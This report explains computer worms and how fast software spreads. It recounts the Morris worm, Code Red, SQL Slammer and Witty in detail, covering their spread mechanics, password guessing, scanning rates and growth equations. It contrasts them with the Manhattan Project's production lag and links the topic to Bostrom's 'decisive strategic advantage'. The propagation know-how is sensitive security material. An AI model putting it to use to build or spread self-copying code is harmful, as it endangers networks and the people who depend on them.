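# Computer worms and how fast software reaches scale

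## What a computer worm is, and what deployment lag means

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one separately. Worms have troubled the internet since 1988, when one spread to thousands of machines and disrupted connections for days. Faster worms since then have reached most vulnerable machines in under an hour. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that the WannaCry worm of 2017 did about $1 billion of economic damage and that NotPetya did about $10 billion the same year.

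Security specialists study worms to stop them, but worms are also useful for studying how quickly a technology can go from working once to working everywhere. Most inventions take years to spread that widely because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. Nobody has to manufacture or ship a worm, so the records of past outbreaks show fairly clearly how fast a technology can spread without those steps.

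### Worms and viruses

The computer scientist Eugene Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defines a worm as a program that can run on its own and passes a complete working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to another program and stays inactive until somebody runs that program. This distinction still works well, though newspapers tend to use the two words interchangeably. Spafford was writing about the 1988 outbreak, and some people wanted to call that program a virus because it was destructive and they thought of worms as harmless. He replied that outsiders can seldom be sure of intent, or even of damage, and that the name should depend on how the program spreads.

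In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reserve "virus" for code that needs some user action to spread, but concede that the line between viruses and worms "is not all that sharp". Halstead and Righetti count many early programs as worms even though they arrived by email and did nothing until the recipient opened an attachment. For questions of speed, the label matters less than what starts the program on a new machine. Weaver and colleagues put programs that someone must be persuaded to open at the slow end of the range, and worms that attack an always-on service at the fast end, because these start running as soon as they arrive.

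### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and payloads

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to take control of a machine. Halstead and Righetti point out that finding the flaw and writing the exploit require different skills. Their study concentrates on a small class of very powerful exploits that work against software on more than 10 million machines, need no action by the victim and give the attacker at least an administrator's control. They consider developing such exploits the main obstacle to building a destructive worm. The security experts and forecasters they surveyed broadly agreed, often rating it at least ten times harder than the rest of the work, although each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

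A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. Its protection is delayed twice, first while the vendor learns of the flaw and writes the patch, and then until the owners of the affected machines install it. A flaw that the vendor does not yet know about is called a "zero-day" and has no patch.

The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the intended work on an infected machine, such as encrypting files. It is separate from the code that spreads the program, and a worm doesn't need one. In 2003 Weaver and colleagues found that the most common case by far was a worm with no payload or one that didn't work. They explained that a worm with a mistake in its payload spreads just as well, whereas a mistake in the spreading code usually stops it from spreading. Even a worm without a payload can do harm, because the traffic it generates clogs networks.

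The installed base is the set of machines already in place that could run a given program. For a worm, it consists of the reachable machines that have the vulnerable software.

The Witty worm outbreak of March 2004 involved all of these. On 8 March the security company eEye found a vulnerability in firewall products made by Internet Security Systems. The two companies announced it ten days later, and Internet Security Systems issued a patch in the form of new software versions without the flaw. The next evening, at about 8:45 Pacific time, somebody released a worm that carried an exploit for the vulnerability. The payload repeatedly overwrote randomly chosen parts of the hard drive until the computer stopped working. The installed base was about 12,000 computers, tiny by internet standards, and the worm infected most of them in roughly 45 minutes.

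These figures come from *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004). The University of California, San Diego, monitors a block of about 1/256 of all addresses in the internet's older numbering system. Almost no real computers use these addresses, so the block receives little legitimate traffic. A worm that picks its targets at random sends about one packet in 256 there, which let the researchers detect infected machines all over the world from a single place. They detected 110 in the first ten seconds, far too many for a worm that had started on one computer and was guessing addresses. The attacker must have had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some of them.

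The victims cared enough about security to run a firewall, but they had not yet installed a patch that was one day old.

### Where the word comes from

Computer worms were named before they became a threat. The name comes from John Brunner's 1975 science fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a program called a "tapeworm" runs loose through a computer network and nobody can kill it while the network exists. A few years later, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, were building programs that moved between machines, and a colleague pointed out the resemblance. They described the work in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (1980) and more fully in *The "Worm" Programs* (March 1982).

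In the early 1970s, Bob Thomas of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman had written an earlier program of this kind, Creeper, which moved from one computer to the next across the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that also copied itself. A companion program, Reaper, was designed to find the copies and shut them down.

The Xerox worms did useful work on idle computers. The research center had more than 100 Alto computers on one local network, and at night most of them ran only a memory test. A worm queried each machine in turn and, if the machine was free, requested a restart and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. It could not take over a busy machine, and its programmers left out the code for writing to a disk so that nobody's files were at risk. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, another telephoned people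 to wake them, and a third tested network connections on as many as 120 machines.

Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few computers and returned in the morning to find dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that one copy of the program had been corrupted in transit, so that each machine that loaded it crashed and the worm then tried another. Some of the computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop in case something like this happened, a special packet that shut down every running worm. It worked, but they still had to restart 100 crashed computers. The stop depended on their having written it into the program in advance, which defenders cannot expect an attacker to do.

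### From an idea to its effect

Any new capability goes through four stages before it has an effect. First someone understands the principle, and then someone builds a version that works. Next comes production, which means making enough copies to matter, and then distribution, which means getting those copies to where they are needed.

Four measures of time apply to this chain. Development time is the time from starting work on a capability to having a version that works. Deployment lag is the time from that first working version to use at the scale where it matters, so it includes both production and distribution. Spread time covers only the period from a program's release to its presence on most of the machines it can reach. Response time is the time defenders need to notice a program, understand it and stop it.

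For a worm, deployment lag and spread time can be nearly equal, so they are easy to confuse. If an attacker finishes a worm and then holds it back for months, the deployment lag includes those months but the spread time does not. A program can also be on every machine it can reach and have no effect until its payload runs.

Witty's spread time, about 45 minutes, is the best known of the four. SQL Slammer, a worm from the previous year, spread half an hour faster. Witty's response time is harder to determine. Half of the infected machines were inactive twelve hours after the start, but Shannon and Moore believe the payload had disabled most of these. Filtering and cleanup helped, but came far too late to prevent the infections. Shannon and Moore judge that both worms spread far faster than people could intervene.

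Witty's development time is not publicly known. Development time and deployment lag together came to little more than a day if Witty's author started from the public announcement, but they could have been much longer if the author knew of the flaw earlier. A day is possible. Five months before Witty, Weaver and colleagues warned that the gap between publishing a flaw and releasing a worm could be "nearly zero", because most of a worm's code has nothing to do with the particular flaw and an attacker can prepare it beforehand. Slapper's author, for example, had put a new exploit into the code of an older worm. A very short development time may therefore only mean that someone did most of the work earlier.

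### Why the atomic bomb needed factories

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how large a part of the chain production can be. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. The Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for $74 million. The Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and the Hanford works in Washington State, which made plutonium, cost $390 million.

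Oak Ridge received 63% of the money, Hanford 21% and Los Alamos 4%. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) estimates that about 80% of the total went on plants to produce fissile material. He argues that the bomb was at least as much a project of industrial production as one of science, and quotes Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, telling Congress much the same in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." He also cites Germany, whose physicists were not hopelessly far behind in their understanding, but which never came close to having a weapon because it never got as far as an industrial programme.

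Even after the Americans had a bomb that worked, they too had to wait for their plants to produce enough uranium or plutonium for each new one. The first test took place on 16 July 1945. Eight days later General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent the Army's chief of staff a schedule, *Plan of Operations* (Groves, 1945). He expected about three bombs in September and possibly seven in December, with a sharp increase early in 1946.

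The bomb still serves as the slow case, even though its deployment lag was short, with only three weeks between the test and the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August. The United States achieved this by building the plants while the design work was still going on, before anyone had shown that a bomb would explode. This was enormously expensive, and all the money could have been wasted. A government that waited for a successful test before breaking ground at Oak Ridge would have faced a lag of years, because physical production can start early but can't be skipped.

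### Why software does not

Once a piece of software works, it only has to be copied. The core of the Witty worm was 637 bytes long, shorter than most paragraphs in this report. A computer can copy that much data in a tiny fraction of a second at negligible cost, and every copy works as well as the original. Each infected machine then sends out copies itself, so the worm spreads faster as it infects more machines, while the attacker's costs barely rise.

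The other half of the explanation is that the hardware was already in place. Manufacturers had built the 12,000 computers that Witty infected, and the cables and routers between them, years before the worm. The computers' owners had bought them for other purposes and were paying for the electricity. Shoch and Hupp had likewise described their building full of idle Altos as a "100-element multiprocessor, in search of a program to run".

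The comparison with the bomb has limits. A worm can spread only to machines that already run the vulnerable software, and Witty ran out of victims at about 12,000. Patches reduce the number of vulnerable machines further, sometimes before the worm arrives. A program that needed rare, expensive hardware would again have a production stage, because someone would have to build the hardware first. The difficulty that software avoids in production also tends to appear in development, where an attacker may spend a long time looking for a good enough exploit. The whole path from idea to effect can therefore be long even when the deployment lag is close to zero.

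### The question in two parts

The first part is the factual question of how close to zero the deployment lag has been in cases with good records, and what made it longer or shorter. Answering it requires dates, infection counts and some mathematics.

The second part is whether a short lag makes a capability decisive. Speed alone cannot settle that, if only because defenders may recover or rivals may soon have the same capability. "Decisive" here refers to a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other respects large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination, as summarized by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the lead required depends on the circumstances, since technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might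 be insufficient today, and that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction.

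## The Morris worm, 1988

The oldest outbreak with good records began on the evening of 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet. The network then linked about 60,000 computers, and most of its users were researchers.

Morris started work on the program in October, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in his criminal case. He wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was, and he meant the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an MIT team's analysis of the worm, reports that an investigator found from Cornell's mail logs that somebody was testing one of its attacks there from 19 October. Development therefore took a few weeks at most, not counting any time Morris had spent finding the flaws.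 A Cornell commission later concluded that he had worked alone and that the program was not the creation of a genius, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

### The first night

Morris launched the worm from a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. The exact time is uncertain. Cornell's logs show either a launch or a final test there just before 5:02 p.m. Eastern time, but Spafford thinks the real release may have been at MIT at about 6 p.m.

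Between 9 p.m. and midnight Eastern time, the worm reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton, the University of Maryland and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, among others. Spafford's chronology puts it at the RAND Corporation in California by 6:30 p.m., but this is probably an unconverted Pacific time, since Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* dates the same infection to 6:24 p.m. Pacific, or 9:24 p.m. Eastern.

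Seeley worked at the University of Utah, where the worm reached the computer science department's main machine at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time. He followed the machine's load average, roughly the number of programs waiting for a turn to run. It was normally below 2 at that time of night, and anything over 20 meant a drastic slowdown. The load reached 5 after half an hour and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 active programs and became unusable. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed the copies at 1:20 a.m. Within 21 minutes new ones had pushed the load to 27, and he shut the machine down.

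Other sites disconnected from the network, including the MIT Media Lab at about 11:40 p.m. and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory before dawn. At 11:30 on Thursday morning, the Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the Arpanet and Milnet, the military's unclassified network, and kept them closed for almost 24 hours.

The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) contains two estimates of how far the worm had spread. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote that it was on more than a thousand computers by midnight. Clifford Stoll of Harvard estimated that it was on about a thousand at 4 a.m., when the overloaded network was already slowing its spread.

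### The routes in

The worm attacked computers running the University of California, Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, or systems derived from it. It spread partly through flaws in two common utilities. Sendmail, which delivered email, had a debugging feature that let an outsider send a program to run in place of a message, and many suppliers left the feature switched on. Finger, which looked up information about users, did not check the length of a request, so an overlong one could overwrite part of the program's memory.

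Neither flaw was entirely new. Several people had already reported the debugging feature to Berkeley. An administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had written to Berkeley about finger after students apparently broke in through a similar program in May 1988, but nobody realized how serious the problem was.

The other routes needed no flaw in the software. Users could list machines they trusted, and anyone logging in from those machines didn't need a password. The worm followed these lists from one computer to the next. It also guessed passwords, first trying variations on the user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the computer's own dictionary. Some sites found that this method quickly broke more than half their passwords. Many people used the same password everywhere, so one correct guess could open accounts on several machines.

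The worm could run only on VAX computers and Sun-3 workstations. Its main part was machine code, which works only on the type of processor it was compiled for, and Morris had included a version for each. His finger attack worked only on the VAX, although Spafford notes that a version for the Sun would have taken a few hours to write. Other machines could not be infected, but the traffic could still affect them. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 infection attempts in twelve hours, all on machines that were not susceptible.

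### One time in seven

Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and give the worm away. He had each new copy check for another on the same machine, and if there was one, a random draw decided which of them would shut down. An administrator could have exploited this check by setting up a fake copy to make real ones quit, so Morris had the worm disregard the check one time in seven. The Second Circuit describes this as the worm copying itself on every seventh "yes". Seeley found that a random test in the reconstructed code let one copy in seven skip the check, and that those copies never shut down.

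Letting an average of one copy in seven stay permanently is harmless only if copies seldom arrive at a machine that already has one. One computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts between midnight and 7:30 a.m., all from machines at Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, the rule alone would have left about 32 permanent copies. Morris had expected routine shutdowns to clear out the extras, but machines were shut down only every week or two.

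Other mistakes made the crowding worse. Copies that lost the draw kept attacking other machines and guessing passwords for some time before quitting. New copies did not inherit a list of infected machines, so they attacked the computer they had come from. Eichin and Rochlis found that the check also failed when several copies started within seconds of each other, or when the machine was too busy to answer in time. An overloaded computer therefore lost its protection against further copies, each of which also searched for more machines to infect. The extra copies made the worm spread faster than Morris intended and led people to notice it.

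The security researcher Steven Bellovin, quoted in Computerwoche, said that Morris had got the arithmetic of exponential growth wrong. McIlroy (2019), a veteran Unix developer, argues that a trial on a small private network would not have revealed the problem. The number of attacks on one machine at any moment is limited to roughly the number of machines in the network, so a small network would have coped easily, and only the internet was large enough to show the fault.

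Morris soon saw that the worm was out of hand, but he could not stop it. Shoch and Hupp had built an emergency stop into their worms at Xerox, but Morris had not. Orman (2003) writes in *The Morris Worm* that he also had no way to trace the worm's progress. He contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who at 3:34 a.m. posted an anonymous warning with instructions for blocking the worm. One of the computers that should have relayed the message was off the network for most of the crisis. The warning reached MIT just before six on Saturday morning, 50 hours after Sudduth sent it, according to the mail headers that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce. Morris was the first author to lose control of a worm on the internet, as happened again on a far larger scale with NotPetya in 2017.

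### Working out the fixes

Administrators at Berkeley noticed an unusual load on their machines soon after the worm arrived at 10:04 p.m., and by 11:40 they had identified two of the ways it spread. At 5:54 on Thursday morning, about 13 hours after the first sighting at Cornell, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for sendmail. He also advised people to rename the compiler, which the worm needed to install itself.

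Machines with the sendmail patch caught the worm again through finger. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger attack by about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his email for some 12 hours. Two people at Purdue University worked it out that evening, but a mail fault kept their explanation on campus. Bostic sent a patch for finger at 7:19 p.m., but it was corrupted on the way, and many sites had nothing usable until Friday.

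Teams at MIT and Berkeley translated the worm's machine code back into a readable program. Many people feared that the worm was secretly altering files or would do damage later. MIT finished at 5 a.m. on Friday and Berkeley four hours later, and neither found any destructive payload.

Disconnecting protected a site from further attacks but also cut it off from the patches. If the site relayed mail for other sites, they had to wait for the patches too. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, which Eichin and Rochlis consider essential to the collaboration between the two universities.

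By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm. Traffic was nearly back to normal by Tuesday 8 November, although a few sites stayed off the internet for more than three weeks. Monitors recorded the last attempted infection in early December.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

Popular accounts usually say the worm infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988* (Toohey, 2025) is a recent example.

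The figure of 6,000 infected machines goes back to a television interview. On Thursday night, a crew from a Boston station interviewed James Bruce, MIT's vice president for information systems, and Jeff Schiller, who managed the campus network. Bruce and Schiller said that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with them, call that rate "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some then wrote that the worm had hit "at least" 6,000 machines.

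Nobody made an official count. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, objects that other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. It cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet and estimated between 1,000 and 3,000 infections. Spafford first wrote that the worm had affected less than 5% of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000. His 2003 paper, *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, raised the figure to between 3,000 and 6,000, citing "some estimates" that it does not identify.

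The Harvard figure deserves the most weight because it came from asking the people affected, but its lower end may be too low. Someone at Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus. That would mean more than 1,250 infections at Stanford alone, unless this hurried report counted machines that the worm had attacked but not infected. A range of 1,000 to 6,000 infections, or about 2% to 10% of the internet, is defensible, and the true number was more likely in the lower half.

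Nobody knows how many of the 60,000 computers the worm could have infected, so even a reliable total of infected machines would not be enough to work out its spread time. It probably infected far more than 10% of the computers that were vulnerable to it. One center at the research institute SRI shut down more than 120 machines on Thursday and found the worm on between a third and a half of them.

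### The cost

According to the Second Circuit, dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Most of the cost was staff time. Two large laboratories reported higher costs to GAO, $72,500 at NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 at Livermore.

Estimates of the total cost vary even more than the infection counts. Virus Bulletin's *Morris Sentenced* compares an industry association's estimate of $96 million with Spafford's $200,000, which it says most knowledgeable observers accepted. The Cornell commission dismissed the higher figure as grossly exaggerated. But Spafford's figure looks too low, because the costs at Ames and Livermore alone would account for all but $27,500 of it. The Harvard researcher's range of $100,000 to $10 million probably includes the true cost, but it is too wide to be of much use.

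A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had never meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction, ruling that the government had to prove only that he intended the unauthorized access.

### A short lag and a small network

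Morris had no staff and needed no production stage. He developed the worm in a few weeks and appears to have finished it on the day he released it. It was on about a thousand computers 7 to 11 hours later, so the deployment lag was less than half a day.

The Morris worm was slow by later standards, partly because of its design. The Witty worm, by comparison, finished spreading in 45 minutes. After each successful infection, a copy of the Morris worm stopped attacking for a while, checked for other copies for two minutes, and went back to guessing passwords. Even so, it had reached a thousand machines before Berkeley released the first patch.

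Defenders cleared most sites within two days, with some luck. The worm was so disruptive that people started investigating it on the first evening. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have stayed hidden for weeks while it changed files.

The internet was also small enough that the people who could fight the worm knew one another, which helped the response. About 40 leading Unix administrators were due at Berkeley that Thursday for an annual workshop. Spafford forwarded Bostic's patch to more than 30 administrators, and the mailing list that grew out of this eventually had over 300 members. When researchers and officials met on 8 November to review the response, they gave almost all the credit to this "old boy network" rather than to formal procedures.

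Sites outside that circle had a harder time. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert, received conflicting instructions and struggled to tell which patches to trust. More than a month later, several manufacturers reportedly still had not supplied patches for sendmail and finger.

After another break-in at the end of November, DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future attacks. At first it covered only the Arpanet and Milnet, and its staff hoped that the internet's other networks would set up their own teams.

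## SQL Slammer, 2003, and the mathematics of worm growth

Nobody recorded the Morris worm's infections as they happened, so nobody could plot its growth. Researchers had better instruments by 19 July 2001, when the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Its growth closely followed an equation epidemiologists had long used for infectious diseases. The same equation explains most of SQL Slammer's spread eighteen months later, when that worm reached nearly all of its targets within about ten minutes.

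### Code Red

Code Red attacked computers that ran IIS, Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye published the vulnerability on 18 June 2001, Microsoft released a patch eight days later, and the worm appeared on 12 July, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown in *Code-Red* (2002). Two eEye employees worked through the night analyzing it, and named it after the variety of Mountain Dew they were drinking.

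The first version spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Each copy picked its targets with a random number generator, but all copies started the generator from the same value, so they attacked the same addresses in the same order. At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a corrected version began to spread. It was almost identical, except that each copy worked through its own random list of addresses. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute.

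Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, followed the outbreak mainly through the block of unused addresses in San Diego that later recorded the Witty worm. They counted a computer as infected if it tried to connect to machines that did not exist. At 16:30 UTC, close to the peak, a campus router began filtering out the worm's traffic to relieve congestion. After that the researchers had only sampled records, so they don't know how long the peak lasted.

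Code Red's author programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC and then flood the White House website with traffic. The attack failed because the worm used the site's numerical address instead of its name, which made the flood easy to avoid. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but some machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch. The worm's requests also crashed printers, routers and modems that it could not infect. One estimate put the cost of Code Red and its successors at more than $2.6 billion, although the worm did no significant damage to the machines themselves.

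### The growth equation

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted a simple mathematical model to Code Red's spread. The internet's older numbering system has 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose N of them belong to vulnerable machines, I of those machines are already infected, and each infected machine tries r random addresses a second.

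A single attempt finds a vulnerable machine that is not yet infected with probability (N − I)/2^32. All the infected machines together make rI attempts a second, so the number of new infections per second is

dI/dt = rI(N − I)/2^32

It helps to combine the constants into a growth rate, b = rN/2^32. This is the number of machines that one infected machine finds per second at the very start, when it has almost no competition. The equation then becomes

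dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

and its solution is

I(t) = N / (1 + e^(−b(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. Plotted against time, this gives an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve.

In the early phase, I is much smaller than N, so the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is exponential. The number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/b seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). This phase takes up most of the first half of the curve. A worm that starts on one machine and has 360,000 to infect needs between 18 and 19 doublings, and after 14 doublings it has infected fewer than 5% of them.

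Growth is fastest at the midpoint, T, when the worm gains bN/4 machines per second and half of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected. After that the curve levels off because the worm wastes more and more of its attempts on machines it has already infected. The curve is symmetric about T, so late in the outbreak the number of uninfected machines halves in the time that the number of infected machines took to double at the start.

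The formula for b also shows that doubling the number of vulnerable machines raises the growth rate as much as doubling the number of attempts per second, as Moore, Shannon and colleagues note in *Internet Quarantine* (2003).

The equation assumes that every infected machine makes attempts at the same constant rate and chooses its targets completely at random. It also assumes that nobody patches, disconnects or repairs a computer during the outbreak, and that no firewall blocks the worm. It describes an average outbreak, but chance has a large effect while only a few machines are infected. Moore and colleagues simulated 100 worms similar to Code Red. After four hours the average worm had infected 55% of the vulnerable machines, but the fastest one in twenty had infected about 80% or more.

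### How well the equation fits

For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues fitted a growth rate of 1.8 per hour, meaning that each infected server found about 1.8 others an hour early on. Their curve reaches its midpoint at 16:54 UTC. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, tracing it back gives a single infected machine at about 09:48, very close to when the outbreak first became visible. Moore and colleagues fitted a slightly lower rate of 1.6 per hour, which implies a peak of 2,400 new infections a minute. They observed a peak of just over 2,000. The model fits both observations well for one with so few parts.

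The model worked less well for estimating the number of vulnerable machines. Computers with inaccurate clocks kept Code Red going past its shut-off date, and it spread again on 1 August, at only 0.7 per hour. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of its July level. But Moore and colleagues saw about 275,000 infected addresses that day, more than three-quarters of the July total. The direct count is probably more accurate, and a fitted growth rate is at best a rough guide to the number of vulnerable machines.

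Code Red's doubling time was about 26 minutes, though many accounts give it as 37, apparently by mistake. At an exponential growth rate of 1.6 per hour, the outbreak grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, in 37.5 minutes, and doubles in 69% of that time.

### The Warhol worm

Staniford and colleagues also used their model to simulate how much faster a worm could spread among 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that made ten attempts a second, much like Code Red, took several hours. One that made 100 attempts a second took less than an hour. When they also gave the faster worm a head start and reduced duplicate searching, it took about 15 minutes.

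"How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time", published in August 2002, predicted a worm that could spread across the internet in fifteen minutes. It called this a "Warhol worm", after Andy Warhol's remark that everyone would one day be famous for that long. SQL Slammer fulfilled the prediction within six months, without the head start or the better search method the paper had described.

### Slammer

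SQL Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, which was Friday night in the United States. It attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 and a smaller version called MSDE.

David Litchfield, a British security researcher, had reported the vulnerability that Slammer exploited to Microsoft, which announced a patch on 24 July 2002 in its bulletin *Buffer Overruns in SQL Server* (2002). With Microsoft's agreement, Litchfield then described the flaw at the Black Hat security conference and demonstrated an exploit. He warned the audience that it could lead to the next big worm if people did not install the patch. According to his account in Threatpost's *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, somebody used his demonstration code as the template for Slammer. The patch was 185 days old when the worm appeared.

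Neither Slammer's author nor the first machine the worm infected has ever been identified, so its development time is unknown, though it may have been short. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) judged the author a decent but unremarkable programmer who had borrowed much of the code and added little that was complicated. The author still made three small mistakes in the random number generator. The worm reached most vulnerable machines at most six months after the exploit was published, and the spread itself took about ten minutes.

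### Why it was faster than Code Red

Slammer and Code Red both searched for victims at random. They differed in what happened after each attempt.

Code Red had to open a connection to an address and wait for an answer before it could send itself, and most addresses never answered. The worm ran about a hundred of these attempts in parallel, but nearly all of them were waiting at any given moment, so its speed depended on network delay. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues put that speed at about six attempts a second in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*.

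Slammer could infect a vulnerable server with a single packet and did not need a reply. The worm was 376 bytes long, and the packet carrying it was 404 bytes, including the addressing information. An infected machine could therefore send copies to one address after another without waiting, limited only by how much data its connection could carry. Researchers saw one machine send 26,000 packets a second and estimated an average of about 4,000 per machine during the early growth.

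A machine infected with Slammer made nearly 700 times as many attempts as one infected with Code Red. But Slammer had only about a fifth as many known targets, so its growth rate works out at roughly 140 times Code Red's.

### Working the numbers

For Slammer, r is about 4,000 and N is at least 75,000. The growth rate is therefore

b = 4,000 × 75,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.07 per second

and the doubling time is 0.69/0.07, or about 10 seconds.

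Slammer's doubling time is usually given as 8.5 seconds. The figure comes from *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, a preliminary online analysis by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, and is based on a growth rate of seven new infections per machine per minute. At that rate, an outbreak doubles in about 6 seconds and grows by a factor of 2.72 in 8.5 seconds. This is the same slip as with Code Red. Several of the same researchers later called the 8.5 seconds a "time constant", which is the correct term.

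| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Attempts per second per machine | about 6 | about 4,000 |
| Growth rate calculated from these | 1.8 per hour | 0.07 per second (4 per minute) |
| Growth rate fitted to the measured curve | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | about 7 per minute |
| Doubling time from the fitted rate | 23 to 26 minutes | about 6 seconds |
| Doubling time as usually published | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |

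The calculated and fitted growth rates agree for Code Red but differ by a factor of 1.7 for Slammer. A gap is unsurprising, since 4,000 scans per second is an approximate average and 75,000 vulnerable machines is only a minimum. The two rates would match if about 125,000 machines were vulnerable. With this evidence, Slammer's doubling time can only be narrowed to six to ten seconds.

The uncertainty in the doubling time makes little difference to the outcome. Sixteen doublings turn one infected machine into 65,536. This takes 2 minutes 16 seconds if each doubling takes 8.5 seconds, 1 minute 36 seconds if each takes six, and 2 minutes 40 seconds if each takes ten.

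### Why the last machines took longer

Slammer's exponential growth slowed earlier than the logistic curve predicts. If the worm had followed that curve to the end, it would have infected 90% of its targets in two to three and a quarter minutes. The published estimate is that it infected more than 90% within ten minutes.

Slammer broke the model's assumption that every infected machine makes attempts at a constant rate, because the worm used up the network's capacity. Vern Paxson, one of the researchers who measured the worm, explained on a network operators' mailing list that a single infected machine could often fill the connection between its site and the internet. A second infected machine at the same site had to share that connection, so the total number of packets leaving the site did not rise.

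Staniford (2003) wrote in *Worm Bandwidth* that Slammer's spread slowed dramatically after about 40 seconds. He presumably counted from when growth became visible, because at the measured rate one infected machine would have led to only about a hundred infections after 40 seconds. He said researchers did not know whether the bottlenecks were at the edge of the internet or in the middle.

Kesidis (2005), in *PSU worm modeling and emulation project*, placed the bottlenecks at the edge of the network. He modelled the internet as 4,099 identical sites with 18 vulnerable servers each, where the first infected server fills the site's connection and later ones add no traffic. The attempts per infected machine therefore fall to an eighteenth of their initial level by the end of the outbreak. The model reproduces the levelling-off of total scanning, but its starting rate of 15,000 attempts a second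 per machine is far above the measured average. Its individual values are therefore better treated as a convenient fit than as facts about real sites.

After about three minutes, Slammer was making more than 55 million infection attempts a second across the internet. That is about 730 for each of the 75,000 infected machines, less than a fifth of the early average. From then on, newly infected machines hardly increased the total, so the worm was no longer speeding up.

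At 55 million attempts a second, Slammer would try a given address every 78 seconds on average. Because it chose addresses at random, some would go untried for much longer, but only 10% would remain untried after three minutes. At that rate, Slammer would have reached 90% of vulnerable machines about six minutes after its release. The online analysis gives a figure of a little more than ten minutes at full speed to cover 90% of the internet, but does not show the calculation. Packets lost on overloaded links might explain the difference.

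### Measuring a ten-minute outbreak

The researchers could not count infections minute by minute because Slammer's random number generator was flawed. Each copy cycled through a fixed set of addresses that covered only part of the internet, and many copies never sent anything to the monitored addresses. The monitors also covered only about one address in 16,000 in total, compared with one in 256 for Code Red.

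But the mistakes did not distort the total amount of scanning. Different copies started at different points, so across thousands of machines every address was about equally likely to receive a packet. The best record came from the University of Wisconsin, which logged packets sent to an unused network of known size. Multiplying its count by the ratio of the internet's size to the network's gave the worldwide total. The logging failed for a while about 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the worm appeared.

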